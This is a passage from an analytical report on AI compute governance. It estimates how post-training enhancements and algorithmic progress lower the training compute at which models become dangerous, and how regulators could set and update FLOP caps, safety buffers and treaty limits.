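The value of M is a guess, and more than 4 OOMs depend on it. One of the few measurements behind it comes from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from several documents. ReAct, a scaffold that alternates reasoning with actions such as searches, had a gain of about 4x on this test, and LATS had a gain of about 400x. Lifland and colleagues had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant, but together the two gave about 1,850x, slightly more than the 1,600x expected if their gains were independent. However, Lifland and colleagues converted all these scores at a fixed 15 points per OOM, so the result shows that the points added up but is much weaker evidence about training compute.

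They also applied the formula at successive dates and fitted a line, which rose by 1 OOM a year. The slope is 0.6 OOMs a year if M is 0.3, and 1.6 if M is 0.8. They ask readers not to take the number too seriously. Newer enhancements tend to use more compute, which makes the trend too steep, while the enhancements they missed make it too shallow. They expect these errors to roughly cancel. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), Lifland repeated the figure of tenfold a year but advised taking it "very lightly".

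Lifland and colleagues also object that the average task is not well defined and that selective publication may inflate the gains reported on it. The gain may depend on the size of the base model, which the estimates don't hold fixed. They cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 benefits less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 did. They came to think that the CEG has serious flaws over long periods, and they tentatively recommend forecasting raw performance instead.

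One of their examples suggests that the total of 4.7 OOMs is too high for some tasks. They consider it practically impossible for enhancements to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, and they estimate that this limits the gain on that task to less than 4 OOMs. The total would also move the assessor's middle guess from 10²⁶ to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. The total is this large partly because it includes basic few-shot prompting and instruction training, which her curve should already assume.

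### A worked shift

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an analyst draws a danger distribution for models that get only a plain prompt. The exponent of the onset follows a bell curve with a median of 27 and a standard deviation of 1, so it is centered higher and is narrower than the assessor's curve. The probability that the onset lies below a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP is Φ(25 − 27) = Φ(−2), or 2.3%.

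The analyst combines gains of 10x from reasoning training, 3x from a scaffold and 10x from extra inference compute. If she treats them as independent, they multiply to 300x, which shifts the distribution down by 2.48 OOMs. The median falls to 24.52 and the probability rises to 68%.

Now suppose she checks how each gain was measured. By Epoch AI's equal division, about 0.5 OOMs of the gain from reasoning training came from longer answers. Her figure for extra inference also starts from a model that answers briefly, so half of that 1 OOM is already counted in the reasoning gain. The scaffold is a fixed workflow that the trained model no longer needs, so it adds nothing. The shift is then 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5 OOMs, and the probability is Φ(−0.5), or 31%.

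She isn't sure about the 1.5, so she gives it a standard deviation of 0.5 OOMs. If this uncertainty is independent of the uncertainty about the onset, the variances add, and the new standard deviation is √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12. The probability becomes Φ(−0.5 / 1.12), or 33%.

| How she combines the gains | Shift (OOMs) | Probability that the onset lies below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| No enhancements | 0 | 2.3% |
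| Largest single gain only | 1 | 16% |
| Allowing for overlap | 1.5 | 31% |
| The same, uncertain by 0.5 OOMs | 1.5 | 33% |
| Lifland and colleagues' formula, M = 0.6 | 1.77 | 41% |
| As if independent | 2.48 | 68% |

The probability depends far more on how overlap is treated than on the uncertainty. Raising the shift from 1.5 to 2.48 OOMs more than doubles the probability, whereas doubling the uncertainty from 0.5 to 1 OOM raises it only from 33% to 36%. Ord's division of the reasoning gain on the MATH test would leave 0.18 OOMs for training, which would lower the total shift to 1.18 OOMs and the probability to 21%.

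One OOM in the starting median changes the probability as much as one OOM in the shift, because the formula uses only the difference between them. If she had started at 26 instead of 27, the shift of 1.5 would give a probability of 69%. So a careful estimate of the shift adds little if the starting median is a careless guess. The width of the original curve has less effect here. With a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the probability is 37%.

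Uncertainty about the shift matters more under a strict cap. For a cap of 10²³ FLOP, it roughly doubles the probability that AI becomes dangerous below the cap, from 0.6% to 1.3%. Someone who wants a very small risk should therefore put more effort into studying unlikely large shifts than into refining the best single estimate.

### Gains that depend on the size of the model

The example moves the whole curve by the same distance, but some enhancements work much better in larger models. Davidson and colleagues note that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), chain-of-thought prompting works only above a certain model size, though that size is falling as developers fine-tune models for the technique.

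Let g(c) be the combined gain, in OOMs, for a model trained with 10ᶜ FLOP. With its enhancements, a model right at the cap performs like a plain model trained with 10^(c + g(c)) FLOP. The probability that the onset lies below the cap is therefore

P(onset < cap) = Φ((c + g(c) − m) / s)

where m and s are the median and standard deviation of the original curve. An analyst needs the gain for models at the cap she is considering, and an average over all sizes can mislead her. The next table uses the same invented curve and compares a uniform shift of 1.5 OOMs with one that grows steadily from 1 OOM at 10²⁴ to 2 OOMs at 10²⁶.

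| Cap (FLOP) | Uniform shift | Shift that grows with size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 7% | 2% |
| 10²⁵ | 31% | 31% |
| 10²⁶ | 69% | 84% |

If gains grow with model size, a strict cap is safer than the uniform shift suggests and a loose cap is more dangerous. The curve also becomes narrower, with a standard deviation of 0.67 instead of 1. Detailed workflows showed the opposite pattern on MLE-bench, where they helped only the weakest model. The overall pattern depends on the mix of enhancements, so an analyst may need to add up the gains separately for each cap.

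Post-training can also change the pattern. Brilliantov and colleagues found that the finished DeepSeek V4 models gained more from access to a command line and files than their preview versions did. They conclude that fluency with tools matters more than size in this setting. A developer under a cap could then train a small model to benefit from tools as much as a larger one does.

### Signs of a bad combination

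Double counting is the easiest mistake to find. For each gain, an analyst can list what the model had before and after. If two gains both include adding the same thing, such as long written reasoning, multiplying them counts it twice. The list should also include the baseline of the original curve.

Gains from unlike benchmarks are harder to combine because there may be no task on which all of them apply. By Davidson and colleagues' straight-line method, adding majority voting to Minerva's extra training multiplied the gain by about 700 on MATH, 36 on undergraduate science and 1.2 on school word problems. Multiplying the voting gain from MATH by the training gain of 5 from the word problems would give 3,500, but the combined gain on the word problems was 6. A total is also suspect if it would lift a very weak old model past a much stronger one on every task, as the comparison between GPT-2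 and GPT-4 shows.

A correctly calculated average gain can also be the wrong choice, because the danger onset depends on the best method available for the dangerous capability. Lifland and colleagues put the gain from Reflexion, a scaffold in which the model reviews its own mistakes, at about 86x on HotpotQA and 5x on a coding test, and used 5x for their average task. For a dangerous task that resembles HotpotQA, using 5x understates the gain by 1.2 OOMs, unless the 86x mainly reflects a flat baseline.

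The number of people trying matters for the same reason. In the worked example, the 0.5 OOMs represented uncertainty about a single shift, and including it barely changed the result. Suppose instead that 100 teams try to enhance a model, with gains that follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 OOMs and a standard deviation of 0.5. The best team would typically reach about 2.75 OOMs, raising the probability from 33% to 77%. Real teams copy one another, so their results would be less independent than this assumes. But an analyst still has to decide whether her range represents her own uncertainty or differences between developers, because the two lead to very different caps.

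### Measuring combined gains directly

Lifland et al. and Davidson et al. both call for experiments that test enhancements in combination. Some existing results come close but add techniques in only one order. AlphaCode's developers added six techniques, one after another, to a model with 1 billion parameters. The share of problems it solved started at 6.7% and went to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2% with successive additions. The last technique appears to have added nothing, but it might have helped a good deal without the others.

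A factorial experiment would settle this by testing every combination of reasoning training, a scaffold and extra inference compute, which makes 2³ = 8 versions of each model. The researchers would run all eight at each size in a model family, with the same inference budget per task in every version without extra inference compute. They could then calculate the interaction I from the scores and compare sizes to see how g changes along the axis. Lifland and colleagues point out that code for many of the enhancements is freely available, so much of the work is running one benchmark on many combinations, though they expect practical difficulties.

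The main difficulty is probably noise, because estimating an interaction requires comparing four scores, each with some error. With n separate tasks per score and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the interaction is about 100/√n points. With 50 tasks that is 14 points, or 1.6 OOMs at the slope of 8.7 points per OOM from the verification example. Reducing the error to 0.3 OOMs would take nearly 1,500 tasks per score. Giving every version the same tasks would lower that number, but the tasks would still have to be much shorter than a month.

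An alternative that takes fewer resources is to observe what developers have already achieved. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses about 7,000 models to estimate a boundary for each amount of pre-training compute, which is the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed. Each model already has whatever combination of enhancements its developers chose, so the analyst doesn't have to multiply separate gains together. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 42% on GPQA. Models without post-training are close to the boundary on a test of knowledge, but well below it on mathematics and on following instructions. A single shift for all capabilities would therefore be too large for some and too small for others.

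The boundary is based on the best results instead of the average, which suits a danger distribution. But because the tests are sets of questions, the boundary leaves out most of what scaffolds and large inference budgets can add. A new recipe could also raise it at any time. Since the boundary already includes post-training, an assessor could start from it and add only the gains from tools and extra inference, measured on models near the boundary.

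## Estimating how fast the distribution moves over time

The assessor's conditions include a date because every gain she combined depends on the methods known at that time. Researchers keep finding better methods, so her curve will keep moving toward lower compute after she draws it. Published estimates of the speed range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A cap that looks safe for four years at the slowest rate would look safe for only about one year at the fastest.

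### New models and old weights

A developer who trains a new model can use every improvement in methods, and so needs fewer FLOP to reach the same capability. A finished model can gain capability only from post-training enhancements, because its pre-training is already done.

Researchers put such gains on one scale with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods since a reference date. If the methods of 2027 are three times as efficient as those of 2026, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2027 has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴, measured in FLOP of 2026. Suppose that a capability always takes the same effective compute E, and that efficiency grows by a factor g each year. After t years, the raw compute needed is

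F(t) = E / gᵗ

so the onset moves down by log₁₀ g orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year.

Suppose, for illustration, that pre-training methods and post-training enhancements each improve threefold a year. A company trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 and publishes it. By 2028, even if new training runs are capped, people can enhance that model to perform like an unenhanced 2026 model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028 benefits from both improvements, a combined factor of 81, and performs like an unenhanced 2026 model trained with 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

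The threefold yearly rate for enhancements is an informal estimate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter on the subject notes that Anthropic gave no reasoning for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) nonetheless combines it with a 4.5-fold yearly rise in raw training compute and a threefold yearly gain from pre-training methods, and concludes that the best models improve as if training compute were growing more than 30-fold a year. Lifland and colleagues tentatively estimated a higher rate for enhancements, tenfold a year, so the rate for old weights is little more than a guess. It probably also slows down for any particular model, because enhancements can get only so much out of a fixed set of parameters.

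### Estimates from pre-training and from pooled benchmarks

Most estimates for new models start from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They began with the usual scaling law, in which loss falls as the number of parameters N and training tokens T grow. Then they let the effective values of N and T rise by a constant factor each year, even if the real values stayed the same, and fitted those factors to the data. Because compute is about 6·N·T, the growth rates add:

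1 / T_C = 1 / T_N + 1 / T_T

Here T_N and T_T are how long better methods take to double effective parameters and effective data, and T_C is the doubling time for effective compute. If better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

The fitted doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.3. Ho and colleagues calculate that better pre-training methods from 2014 to 2023 had the same effect as using 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold.

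They are cautious about the long extrapolation because they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Their method can't separate better algorithms from better training text, and it leaves out post-training. After updating the data, Epoch AI widened the interval to 1.5 to 64 times a year. It also reports a criticism by Parker Whitfill, who argued that growth might be up to nine times slower without the fitted model's assumption that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time.

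*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, measures capability instead of loss. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale and described a model's capability as

capability = k · ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. To estimate k they needed models of different sizes built with the same recipe, and they had three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

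The result is very sensitive to k, which was estimated from twelve models. The yearly factor is 4 with the value of k from Llama 2 and 20 with the value from Llama 3.1. Together, the confidence intervals for the three families run from 1 to 50. Estimating k from every model with known compute lowers the factor to 2.7, which is probably too low because the fit counts some of the gain from better methods as gain from compute.

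### Scher's catch-up rate

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft treaty, published in December 2025. Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a level of capability that some model has already reached. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from Artificial Analysis, whose index then averaged ten benchmarks. His procedure has three steps:

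1. Choose a score on the index, such as 30, and find the first model to reach it.
2. Find each later model that reached the score with less training compute than any model before it.
3. Draw the best-fitting line through those models, with the release date on one axis and the logarithm of compute on the other. The slope is the rate.

He repeated this at intervals of five points. Some of the results were:

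| Score | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9 times |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 times |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17 times |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 times |

The median across score levels was a factor of 16 per year. Scher also calculated a mean, giving more weight to the levels he trusted more, and got 1.76 OOMs, or a factor of 57, which he rounds to 60. That mean depends heavily on the score of 45, and without that level the same weights give 1.39 OOMs, or a factor of about 25. Scher's forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

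He also compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and did better on the tests. Training compute fell 11-fold in that time, which is a rate of about 47-fold a year.

### Objections to the high figure

A critic in the comments on Scher's post suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had set the starting points too high. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. GPT-4 may be a bigger problem. It scores 21.5, but earlier and weaker models lacked either a score or a compute estimate, so GPT-4 also starts the lines for 5, 10 and 15. Those lines begin with far more compute than such low scores needed, which makes the fall look steeper, so Scher gave these levels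 less weight.

The critic's broader complaint was that a method can't be reliable if its answers range from almost no progress to 30,000 times a year. The trend lines follow whichever model used the least compute, so one underestimate can set the trend, and early errors in the compute data had pushed Scher's result to 200 times a year. Short periods can also exaggerate the rate. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which matched Grok 4 about a month later with about a fifth of the compute. If that gain were repeated every month for a year, it would multiply to 5¹², or more than 200 million. Scher replied that he doesn't trust the exact number either, but that most of his results are well above 3 times a year.

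Scher accepts that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, and that this inflates the rate. He defends counting distilled models because developers will by default use existing models to help train new ones. He thinks it matters little that newer models reason for longer, since a determined attacker can easily afford a few dollars of inference. In one study he cites, a successful software exploit cost about $24. Ignoring the longer reasoning is reasonable for someone who needs only a few answers, but it creates a risk of double counting. Qwen3-30B-A3B generated about 60 million tokens to complete the tests, while Qwen2.5-72B generated 8.5 million. By Ord's rule of thumb, seven times as much inference is worth about 0.6 OOMs of training compute. Removing that lowers the yearly rate from 47 to about 5, which is too low because the newer model also scored higher. An assessor who has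 already shifted her curve to account for long reasoning should therefore use a lower rate for the drift.

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Epoch AI notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would imply a million-fold difference in efficiency between two models with fairly similar architectures. Epoch attributes most of the difference to better training data, including text written by stronger models, and to methods that help more at larger scales.

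*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, puts the gain from the core learning algorithm since 2018 at probably less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. As a check, it compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat cost $73, and training GPT-2 seven years earlier cost about $43,000. The essay roughly divides this 600-fold fall into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that uses the chips better, and 8 from better data. Cheaper hardware and better use of chips save money but don't reduce FLOP. The other two factors give a 40-fold fall in FLOP over seven years, or 1.7 times a year. The breakdown is guesswork by someone who admits to having no experience of training language models, and it leaves out reasoning training.

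A dangerous model is equally dangerous whether its efficiency comes from an algorithm or from data, but the source affects who can build one. Anyone can use an idea from a published paper, while companies spend billions of dollars on private data. The source also affects which rate an assessor should use. Catch-up rates describe progress after one developer has reached a capability, when others know it is possible and can learn from the leading model's answers. If no model has the dangerous capability yet, there is nothing to distil it from, so the slower estimates are a better guide to when it will first appear. Scher's catch-up estimates are a better guide once a dangerous model exists and others can use it.

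Allowing for these problems, Epoch AI's newsletter estimates a rate of about 10 times a year for all training compute, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Scher and his critic made similar predictions to each other. In September 2025 the most efficient model with a score of 65 had taken 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that a year later the figure would be about 1.9 × 10²³. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold fall, but thought this measure probably overstates real progress. That year has passed, but the predictions are harder to check if the index has changed its mix of tests, as Scher expected.

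### How long a margin lasts

Suppose the onset stands at 10²⁶ FLOP and a cap at 10²⁴. The margin is a factor of 100, and it disappears after

t = log(10²⁶ / 10²⁴) / log g

years. The table gives this time for four of the published rates. The last two columns use the assessor's curve instead of a single onset, and show the probability that the onset lies below the cap, which is 9% at the start.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until the margin is gone | Probability after 1 year | Probability after 2 years |
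|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 4.2 | 15% | 24% |
| 6 times (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 2.6 | 21% | 38% |
| 16 times (Scher, median) | 1.7 | 30% | 61% |
| 60 times (Scher, weighted mean) | 1.1 | 44% | 85% |

At 6 times a year, the middle guess takes 2.6 years to reach the cap, but the probability more than doubles in the first year. The table assumes that the assessor has not yet counted any of the coming improvements in her conditions. For a published model that nobody trains again, she would use a rate for enhancements only. At Anthropic's rate of 3 times a year, the factor of 100 would last 4.2 years.

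The uncertainty that the rate adds grows with time, unlike her uncertainty about the onset. Scher's interval from 2 to 200 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.78 OOMs a year. If the true rate is constant but unknown, the drift alone has a standard deviation of 1.56 OOMs after two years, slightly more than the 1.5 she started with. The margin of 100 would last 6.6 years at the low end of the interval and about 10 months at the high end.

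### Whether an index in FLOP is stable enough

An index that changes this fast may not be useful. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites rates at which the compute needed falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and warns that governments would have to keep lowering a threshold to keep dangerous models above it. As the compute needed falls, developers could also train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors, and if one consumer chip were enough, control through compute would probably become infeasible. An A100 chip can perform about 10²² FLOP in a year. If models now became dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute needed would fall to 10²² FLOP in 8.4 years at the 3-fold rate, and in a little over two years at the 60-fold rate.

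The movement is also uneven. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gain in their experiments, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the change from LSTMs to Transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between parameters and data. They describe long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare large changes. If progress comes this way, a yearly average is a poor guide to a margin of two years. For example, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training gave a gain of about 10 times, equal to about two years of progress at 3 times a year, and the gain arrived within months. The rate also differs by level of capability. A direct comparison in an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found yearly falls ranging from 2 to 400 times.

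More training compute still increases capability at any given date. According to the formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ten times the compute raises capability by about 0.39 units, while a year of better methods raises it by about 0.30. So a developer held to a tenth of the compute would be about 1.3 years behind, and one held to a hundredth about 2.6 years. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of past gains in text prediction to larger models and datasets, and the rest to algorithms.

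*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows at least tenfold a year, with hardware improving 1.5-fold, spending growing 2.5-fold and algorithms improving threefold. A fixed cap on FLOP would stop hardware and spending from adding to the largest training runs, which would cut growth from 1.05 orders of magnitude a year to 0.48. If algorithms instead improve 60-fold a year, the same cap would remove only about a quarter of the growth.

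Whether the lead from extra compute lasts depends on how one measures it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers whose spending on training grows exponentially with those whose spending stays fixed. Both groups benefit from better algorithms and cheaper hardware. The paper proves that the gap between the groups eventually shrinks to zero on any measure with an upper limit, such as a benchmark scored out of 100, but never does on some measures without a limit.

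One estimate is that halving a model's errors takes about 90 times as much compute. Suppose a small model fails on 10% of tasks and a model trained with 90 times the compute fails on 5%. If the effective compute of both then grows another 90-fold, they fail on 5% and 2.5%. The gap in scores has halved from 5 points to 2.5, but the larger model still makes half as many errors, which matters a great deal in a long project where any error causes failure.

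A developer under a cap on training compute is in a similar position to one with a fixed budget, except that cheaper hardware doesn't raise a limit on FLOP. If the danger is a fixed level of ability, such as explaining one procedure correctly, a capped model will reach it once algorithms have improved enough, and the fact that larger models are more capable doesn't protect against that. If the danger comes from being far ahead of everybody else, ranking models by training compute stays informative for longer, even as the compute needed for any particular capability falls.

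### Whether a cap would slow the drift

The rates above describe a period when developers were training ever larger models, and progress might be slower if they stopped. Some methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones, as the Transformer did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Epoch AI reports that all the improvements in those experiments, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, together give a gain of more than 20,000 times. Even if researchers had found nothing new while runs grew, a statistical fit would have shown rapid algorithmic progress, because the same few ideas saved more compute at larger scales. The extrapolation goes five OOMs beyond the largest experiment, though, so the size of the effect at realistic scales is very uncertain.

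*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability grows in proportion to both training compute T and algorithm quality A as long as T is larger than A, but can't exceed T². If T stays at 1,000 units, improving A from 100 to 1,000 raises capability from 100,000 to 1,000,000, and improving A further adds nothing. In that case, a cap on training compute would eventually stop the drift. But the paper also notes that researchers facing a long-term limit on compute might develop algorithms that make ever better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Epoch AI's newsletter reports that capabilities kept improving during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and argues that better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale.

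*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the most direct test. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the paper that introduced each one to estimate how many FLOP its experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. He then counted how many of these innovations a given compute limit would have allowed.

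About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if each research team had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips. Either limit is far stricter than a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which most proposals would apply to single training runs, not to small experiments. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. The experiments behind the original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one A100 could perform in a day and a half. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equivalent to nearly two years of the whole field's progress.

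Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If a cap did block half of progress on a logarithmic scale, a rate of 3 times a year would fall to 1.7, and the margin of 100 would last 8.4 years instead of 4.2. A rate of 60 times a year would fall to 7.7, and the margin would last 2.2 years instead of 1.1. That would be a useful delay, but blocking half of progress would take a cap at the level of GPT-2, and the calculation assumes that the blocked innovations were worth as much as the others.

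Barnett's count could be wrong in either direction. He includes only successful experiments from the first paper on each method, so he misses failed attempts and later work showing that the method still helps in large models. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Epoch AI's newsletter says many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. But a developer under a cap only needs methods that work at the size of the cap, and can legally test them at that size. Barnett also leaves out post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened, and the private work of closed companies.

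Among innovations that needed significant compute, the FLOP used in experiments rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks caps near that level could then start to slow progress. He also expects researchers short of compute to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. He thinks a strict cap might push them toward methods that take little compute to develop and work best in small models, which are the methods that lower the onset beneath a cap.

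## Choosing how to state and use an estimate that will move

An estimate of danger-onset compute starts going out of date as soon as the assessor finishes it, because researchers keep finding methods that need fewer FLOP. She can state the estimate in a form that allows for this, and a government that relies on it can add a safety margin or extra rules. All of these options need information, some of which may not exist yet.

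### Forms the estimate can take

The simplest form is a distribution over raw FLOP with a date and an expiry. The expiry depends on how much risk the government will accept. Suppose the distribution has a median of 10ᵐ FLOP and a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude (OOMs), the cap is 10ᶜ FLOP, and the onset falls by d OOMs a year. Let p be the highest acceptable probability that the onset lies below the cap, and z the point on a standard bell curve with a share p to its left. The estimate then supports the cap for

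t = (m − c + s · z) / d

years. The assessor's curve has m = 26 and s = 1.5. For a cap of 10²⁴ and an acceptable probability of 20%, z is −0.84, so the numerator is 0.74. At the published rates of progress, the estimate expires after:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Expiry |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 19 months |
| 6 times | 11 months |
| 16 times | 7 months |
| 60 times | 5 months |

A government could also lower the cap on a schedule to keep the probability at 20%. On her curve, the cap would start at 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two years later it would be 6 × 10²³ at the 3-fold rate and 2 × 10²² at the 16-fold rate.

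An estimate with an expiry date fails if people keep quoting it after it expires, or if a large improvement arrives early. A new method worth one order of magnitude would raise the probability for the 10²⁴ cap from 9% to 25% within months, so the estimate also needs a rule for early review.

Alternatively, the assessor could put effective compute on the axis, measured in FLOP of 2026. Her median could then stay at 10²⁶ for as long as the efficiency factor captured every improvement. But someone would have to measure that factor, and the uncertainty would be as large as before. With yearly gains anywhere from 3-fold to 60-fold, a run of 10²⁴ raw FLOP in 2027 would have an effective compute between 3 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁵, and her probability would be between 15% and 44%. Inspectors couldn't check the effective compute figure, because it depends on a company's private methods and data. A developer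 knows its own methods and can compare each new model with its last, so effective compute suits a company's internal decisions better than a treaty.

A surface over training and inference compute gives a probability for each combination of the two. The table uses the assessor's curve and Ord's factor of 0.7 OOMs of training for each OOM of inference, and it assumes inference can replace at most 2 OOMs of training compute.

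| Training compute (FLOP) | Her inference budget | 100 times as much | 10,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 9% | 34% | 50% |
| 10²⁵ | 25% | 61% | 75% |
| 10²⁶ | 50% | 82% | 91% |

To use the surface, a government has to decide how much inference compute a malicious user could afford. If that is 10,000 times her budget, a cap on training compute would have to be as low as 10²² FLOP to keep the probability at 9%. That figure is doubtful because it assumes that inference can improve a very small model as much as a large one. Using the surface also requires an exchange rate and a limit measured on the dangerous capability itself, but researchers have mostly measured them on mathematics, programming and science questions.

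The assessor could also define the danger by results on capability tests and use FLOP only to decide which models to test. A good test covers training data, scaffolds and inference together, so she doesn't have to add up separate gains. Testing requires access to the model and a team skilled enough to elicit its best performance. The main drawback is that the model already exists by the time anyone can test it. For this reason, Scher and colleagues chose to limit training by compute, though they would prefer to limit it by capability.

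Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators run a broad set of tests and adjust the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models. For example, applying the 11-fold fall between the two Qwen models that Scher compared would lower a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP to about 9 × 10²³. But part of that fall came from extra inference, so regulators would have to fix the inference budget for the tests to avoid lowering the threshold too far. They would also need to watch for models tuned to the tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin to allow for such imprecision, and leave open which tests to use.

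For a treaty, a raw FLOP threshold with an expiry date is probably the best choice, because inspectors can check it before a run starts. The assessor can choose the number from the surface and correct it at each renewal using capability tests.

### A margin for enhancements nobody has found yet

Pre-release tests measure what a model can do with the enhancements available at the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one currently considered hazardous.

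The buffer should be larger the longer a developer must wait before it can react. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model after the next test. Publishing the weights removes these options, so the buffer then has to cover every enhancement people will find while the model is in use.

If enhancements improve a finished model tenfold a year, as Lifland and colleagues tentatively estimate, a hosted model tested every six months could gain up to half an OOM between tests, and a published model in use for three years could gain three OOMs. If the danger starts at a score of 60 on some test, and each OOM is worth 8.7 points, as in the verification example, protections should be triggered at 56 for the hosted model and 34 for the published one. At Anthropic's informal rate of threefold a year, the triggers would be 58 and 48.

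Davidson and colleagues expect the gains from some kinds of enhancement to run out. Majority voting and picking the best of many answers are obvious ideas, and much better ways to choose among answers may not exist. They see more room for progress in tools, agent designs and ways to generate training data. The buffer should therefore be larger for an agent than for a system that only answers questions.

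An assessor who has already moved her curve to allow for future enhancements shouldn't also add a margin for them. She can instead state the curve for today's methods and let the government choose the margin, so that everyone can see how large it is.

### How developers decide when to test again

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two triggers for a new assessment: growth in effective compute since the last assessment, and the number of months over which enhancements had accumulated. Using calendar time avoided the need to measure each enhancement.

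If a company's measure of effective compute ignores post-training enhancements, a model can improve more between tests than either trigger suggests. Suppose the company tests again after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months. At the tenfold yearly rate, enhancements could add a factor of 3.2 in six months. A model just short of both triggers could then have gained almost 13-fold (1.1 OOMs) without a new test, so the buffer would have to be at least that large.

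Other companies have mostly been vaguer about how often they test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' published safety policies for SaferAI, the organisation behind Lifland's forecast. They gave Anthropic full marks for how often it tests, because it alone specified both a time interval and a change in compute. The South Korean company Naver got 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less.

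Companies scored worse on whether their assessments allow for post-training enhancements. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Microsoft promised to retest its models at least every six months to check for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Seven companies again scored 10% or less, mostly because their policies didn't address the question.

These scores measure what the companies promised in writing, so a company may do more or less in practice. The scores for Anthropic also apply to its policy before version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026. The old triggers are still a useful model for other developers, but they shouldn't be read as Anthropic's current rules.

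### Three limits in the MIRI researchers' draft

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty of November 2025 would cap new training, separately limit improvements to existing models, and require monitoring of smaller runs. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision format.

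| Limit (FLOP) | Rule for runs above it | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
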